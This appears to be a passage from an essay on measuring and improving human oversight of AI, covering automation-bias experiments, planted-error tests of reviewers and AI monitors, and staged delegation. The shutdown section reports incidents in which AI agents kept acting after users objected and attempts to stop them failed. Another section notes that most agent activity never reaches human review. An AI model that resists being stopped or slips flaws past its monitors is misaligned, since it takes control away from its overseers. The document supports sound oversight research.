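Operators of a reliable system rarely see it fail, so a trainer can deliberately make it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They told all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it missed two of ten faults.

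In the test that followed, the aid correctly announced nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had practised. The 18% is two people out of 11, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the practised group overlooked it. The warned students had apparently learned from the aid's first miss what the practised students had learned in training. The advantage of practice is that people learn this when nothing is at stake.

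The benefit did not extend to wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of participants followed it, with no real difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Earlier work from the same laboratory had found the reverse. Practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch more closely for missed alarms.

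Training therefore has to include each important type of failure. The finance official would need to practise on cases where the system had flagged innocent people and cases where it had missed thieves. This would take time, since even the students' programme needed two four-hour sessions. Bahner and colleagues measured what people did, not how much control they felt they had, so their results apply only to actual control.

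### Warnings, prompts and a second person

A briefing is much cheaper than a training programme. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students did a simulated flight task, alone or in pairs. The automated aid gave each crew six wrong instructions, all contradicted by instruments the students knew to be accurate, and failed to announce six events.

Working in pairs, adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, and telling people during training that they must verify made no significant difference to the number of errors. A briefing that explained automation bias reduced the average number of wrong instructions that people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, which raised the share they caught from 36% to 57%. But it did not help people notice events that the aid had missed.

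The result for pairs casts doubt on rules that require a second person to confirm a decision, such as the EU's rule on biometric matches. However, the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and the pair did the task together. Two people who judge separately, with different information, might do better.

Organisations could instead tell reviewers how reliable the system is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. Another of Skitka's experiments suggests that these may not be enough, because people can underestimate a system and still rely on it to monitor for them. Students with an automated aid believed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 among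 students without an aid.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. Skitka's briefing fits this conclusion. It reduced the bias, but briefed students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

### Holding people accountable for accuracy

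In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this effect, so offices that measure their reviewers by speed may not see the same benefit.

Results from other experiments are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students who were accountable for their performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make professional pilots accountable, with no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, made fewer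 errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

Accountability can also make it harder to learn from mistakes. In research on pilots, those who answered to a supervisor were less likely to consider how they themselves could have avoided a close call. And if the finance official cannot see the bank records, being held responsible will give her a reason to worry about wrong orders without helping her find them.

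The evidence therefore supports holding a reviewer accountable for her accuracy when she has the information she needs. Doing so also requires someone to know how accurate she is.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

Airport security directly tests whether screeners notice threats. Software inserts the image of a weapon or a bomb into the X-ray picture of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells her that it was a test. An organisation could test the people who review an AI's work in the same way, by adding known errors to their normal queue and making sure that none takes effect if a reviewer approves it. Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment worked this way.

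How many planted errors would the finance ministry need? To estimate a catch rate *c* to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number is about

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) ÷ 0.10²

This is largest when *c* is 0.5, which gives 96.04, or 97 after rounding up. Nobody knows the rate in advance, so 97 is the safe choice. If the official catches 40 of the 97 planted orders, her estimated catch rate is 41%, and the true rate is probably between 31% and 51%. At two planted orders a day, the test would take about ten weeks and a little over three hours of her time.

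| Aim | Planted errors needed |
|---|---:|
| Estimate the rate to within 10 points, if it is near 50% | 97 |
| Estimate the rate to within 10 points, if it is near 90% | 35 |
| Estimate the rate to within 5 points, if it is near 50% | 385 |
| Show that the rate is at least 95%, with no misses | 59 |
| Show that the rate is at least 99%, with no misses | 299 |

An estimate with a ten-point margin of error is precise enough to reveal a large illusion of control, but not to show that control is excellent. If the estimated catch rate is 90%, reviewers might be missing a fifth of errors or almost none. To support the 99.93% catch rate that the ministry's risk form implied, the official would have to catch about 4,300 planted errors in a row.

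The test also has to resemble the real work. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A ministry that planted 60 errors a day would therefore probably overestimate the official's catch rate. Serious errors need a separate sample, because the catch rate for routine errors may be a poor guide to the rate for serious ones. Even then, the test cannot measure how well the official catches the kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

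*EduPanel* (2026) used planted errors to test experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At the same rates, the finance official would stop two or three of the day's six wrong orders and refuse about 23 correct ones. A test that counted only caught errors would miss these wrong refusals.

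The experts could also revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's, and did so in 21% of cases when the AI's rating was wrong and 17% when it was right. Their ability to recognise bad AI ratings therefore had little effect on when they revised their own.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that an organisation cannot judge how well reviewers are overseeing AI by asking how confident they are. In this study, 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The share of defects they found varied substantially from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same. They ran tests and inspected outputs, yet did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect, so counting their checks would have been just as misleading. The study is among the most direct evidence that people overseeing current AI systems cannot tell when their oversight is weak.

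*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws throughout their agents' work and publish the share that get past both AI monitors and human reviewers. It estimates that less than 0.01% of agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. Testing only the reviewers would therefore be misleading, because they see only what the monitors send them. If monitors forwarded 60% of the flaws and reviewers recognised half of those, they would catch only 30% of all the flaws. The proposal would measure the combined miss rate, which is the figure that matters to the public, but it has not yet been tested.

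Planting errors mainly corrects reviewers' perceived control. It may also raise their actual control, since they learn what they missed. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards.

### Changing what people review

An organisation can replace people in the types of review they do poorly. The best evidence is for automated checks on routine actions, such as the one that stopped 89% of dangerous commands while human testers stopped fewer than 14%. Automating these checks increases actual control over the outcome, but it also delegates the checking to a machine, which itself needs to be tested with planted errors.

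A related approach is to let an AI system decide what people look at first. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Security analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as a control group, and the accuracy of their verdicts improved by 77%. Both the order of the queue and the agent's explanations contributed to these gains.

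Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, though random assignment makes the comparison more credible. The bigger limitation is that analysts could find more malicious emails per minute without missing fewer of them. If the agent puts a dangerous email at the bottom of the queue, an analyst may never open it. Reviewing a small random sample from the bottom would show how often this happens.

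Other changes are still proposals. One is to give people fewer, larger decisions, such as approving an agent's plan instead of every command. Tomašev and colleagues argue that organisations need to establish how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue, much as they limit how many employees report to one manager. Larger decisions might hold a reviewer's attention better, but each covers more steps that could go wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by looking only at its outputs, and need to be involved while it is working. That would favour more frequent checks, which conflicts with giving people fewer decisions unless reviewers check only a few well-chosen points during the task.

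Another proposal is for an agent to make the best case for every reasonable option before it recommends one. This might have helped the analysts who followed an agent's preferences without noticing them. But an agent can still argue better for the option it favours. A trial could use the same design as the analyst experiment, with a coin flip to set the agent's preference, and test whether the preference changed fewer decisions when the agent first argued for every option.

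### Explanations and approvals that backfire

The effect of explanations depends on whether the reviewer can check them. They are a popular remedy because they appear to give reviewers the information they lack. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *AI Consilium* describes a study in which AI-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

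In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy on clinical questions from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from an AI that cited sources for its answers. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer.

| What physicians did when they disagreed with the AI | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---:|---:|
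| Adopted the AI's answer when it was right | 34% | 77% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 92% | 35% |

A supporting source made physicians much better at accepting good advice from the AI but much worse at rejecting bad advice. Whether it helped overall depends on how often the AI was right when it disagreed with the physician. Assuming that one of the two was right in each disagreement and that all errors were equally harmful, the source helped overall if the AI was right in more than 57% of disagreements. If the AI's rare errors are much more harmful than a physician's, the source could easily do more harm than good even above 57%.

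The physicians decided for themselves which sources were supportive, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Wrong answers with a convincing source may also be more plausible to begin with. Still, these physicians had looked at the evidence, and it wrongly reassured them.

An additional approval step can increase losses even if it does no harm by itself. If an organisation records on its risk form that a second approver stops half of the remaining errors, but she actually catches none, it could delegate twice as much and stay within a fixed limit on assessed losses, while its real losses would double.

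### Independent assessors, premortems and past failures

The best evidence for independent assessment comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year field experiment in which some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked their measurements. The auditors reported emissions more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

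That result covers both kinds of improvement, since more accurate reports led to better behaviour. But the original auditors had been misreporting figures to please clients, so the experiment is better evidence about dishonest assessments than about sincere mistakes. It also changed several things at once. An independent assessor of AI oversight who only read the risk register would probably repeat its errors, so she would need the power to run planted-error tests.

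A premortem takes less effort. Before a project begins, the team imagines that it has failed badly and writes down the reasons. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 people to evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the experiment could not establish how good the plan was. For an AI system, a premortem would be most useful for coming up with errors to plant.

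Comparing a project with past failures can give the team a more realistic starting point. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take even when they recalled that earlier ones had run late. Their predictions became realistic when they also had to connect those delays with the task in front of them.

An assessor could apply this by starting from catch rates measured elsewhere, such as 14% for dangerous commands or 44% for wrong ratings, and asking for evidence that her own reviewers do better. Those rates come from very different tasks, so they should not replace testing them directly. But a manager who had to explain why her reviewers would catch 95% might realize that the figure was a guess. Nobody has yet tested whether this approach changes how much authority institutions give to AI.

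### Rehearsing a shutdown

A stop button is useful only if someone presses it in time and it works. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classified 695 incidents involving AI agents. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no meaningful chance to stop it before it took effect. In another 42, someone recognised the problem, but trying to stop the agent or hand the task to a person did not restore control. Most often, in 25 cases, the agent carried on although its user objected.

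These counts do not show how often stops fail, because successful stops are seldom reported as incidents. But they are a good reason to test a stop before relying on it. In a rehearsal, staff would let an agent take a harmful-looking action in a safe environment and time the response. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the delay into the time from the agent's action to an automatic warning, from the warning to human review, and from the review to a remedy.

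Suppose, with invented figures, that a rehearsal shows it takes five minutes for a warning to appear, 30 more for someone to press the stop button, and two more for the agent to stop. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 222 actions in those 37 minutes. A faster stop button could save at most two minutes, whereas a rule that pauses the agent as soon as the warning appears would save 32. Without the rehearsal, the organisation might well have spent its money on the button.

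Shutdown drills could increase people's actual control by making them faster, and would also show how much control they have. Knight Capital's staff spent about 45 minutes trying to repair a router that they could have disconnected, and a drill might have settled in advance who could disconnect it. However, a drill that everyone expects, with the best engineers on duty, could produce a false sense of security. A realistic drill may also interrupt work that depends on the system. The argument for shutdown drills is based on incidents like Knight Capital's and on experience in other industries, not on trials with AI systems.

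### Widening authority in stages

An organisation can also begin with little delegation and increase it as evidence accumulates. Utah began such a pilot on 5 October 2026 (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Nolla Health's AI system can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of medicines applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and checks a weekly sample from then on.

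Decisions about acne cream are a sensible place to start delegating to AI, because a patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates her skin. Tomašev and colleagues propose stricter oversight when a task is hard to reverse or its result is hard to verify. No trial has tested this proposal, but it follows from the formula for residual risk. When each error causes little loss, an organisation can tolerate catching a smaller share of errors while it learns.

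Each stage gives physicians a different kind of control. In the first 100 cases, they can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, they can only discover it after the patient has received it and limit the harm. Once weekly sampling begins, they will not see most prescriptions, but they can still control the system's future behaviour. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the system develops a fault that affects 2% of prescriptions, each weekly sample has a 33% chance of including a faulty one, so the fault would go unseen for about three weeks on average.

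The stages also reveal only fairly common errors. If a physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If there are none in the first 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Those limits assume that physicians notice every error. If they catch only 44%, like the experts who reviewed teaching videos, the limits rise to nearly 7% and 1.4%. There is about a 61% chance that an error that harms one patient in 1,000 will not occur among the first 500.

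The number of patients alone is therefore a weak reason to loosen oversight. Planting wrong prescriptions in the first stage would show how many errors the physicians catch, and therefore how reliable a clean record is. But adding about 100 of them would double the work of that stage, and physicians would be more alert if half the prescriptions they saw were wrong. Spreading them across the second stage, when physicians review another 400 cases, would be better.

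An organisation that delegates in stages should also decide, before the pilot starts, which results would make it require human approval of every decision again. By the 500th patient, the system will have customers and revenue, and managers will find it harder to accept that a result is bad enough to go back.
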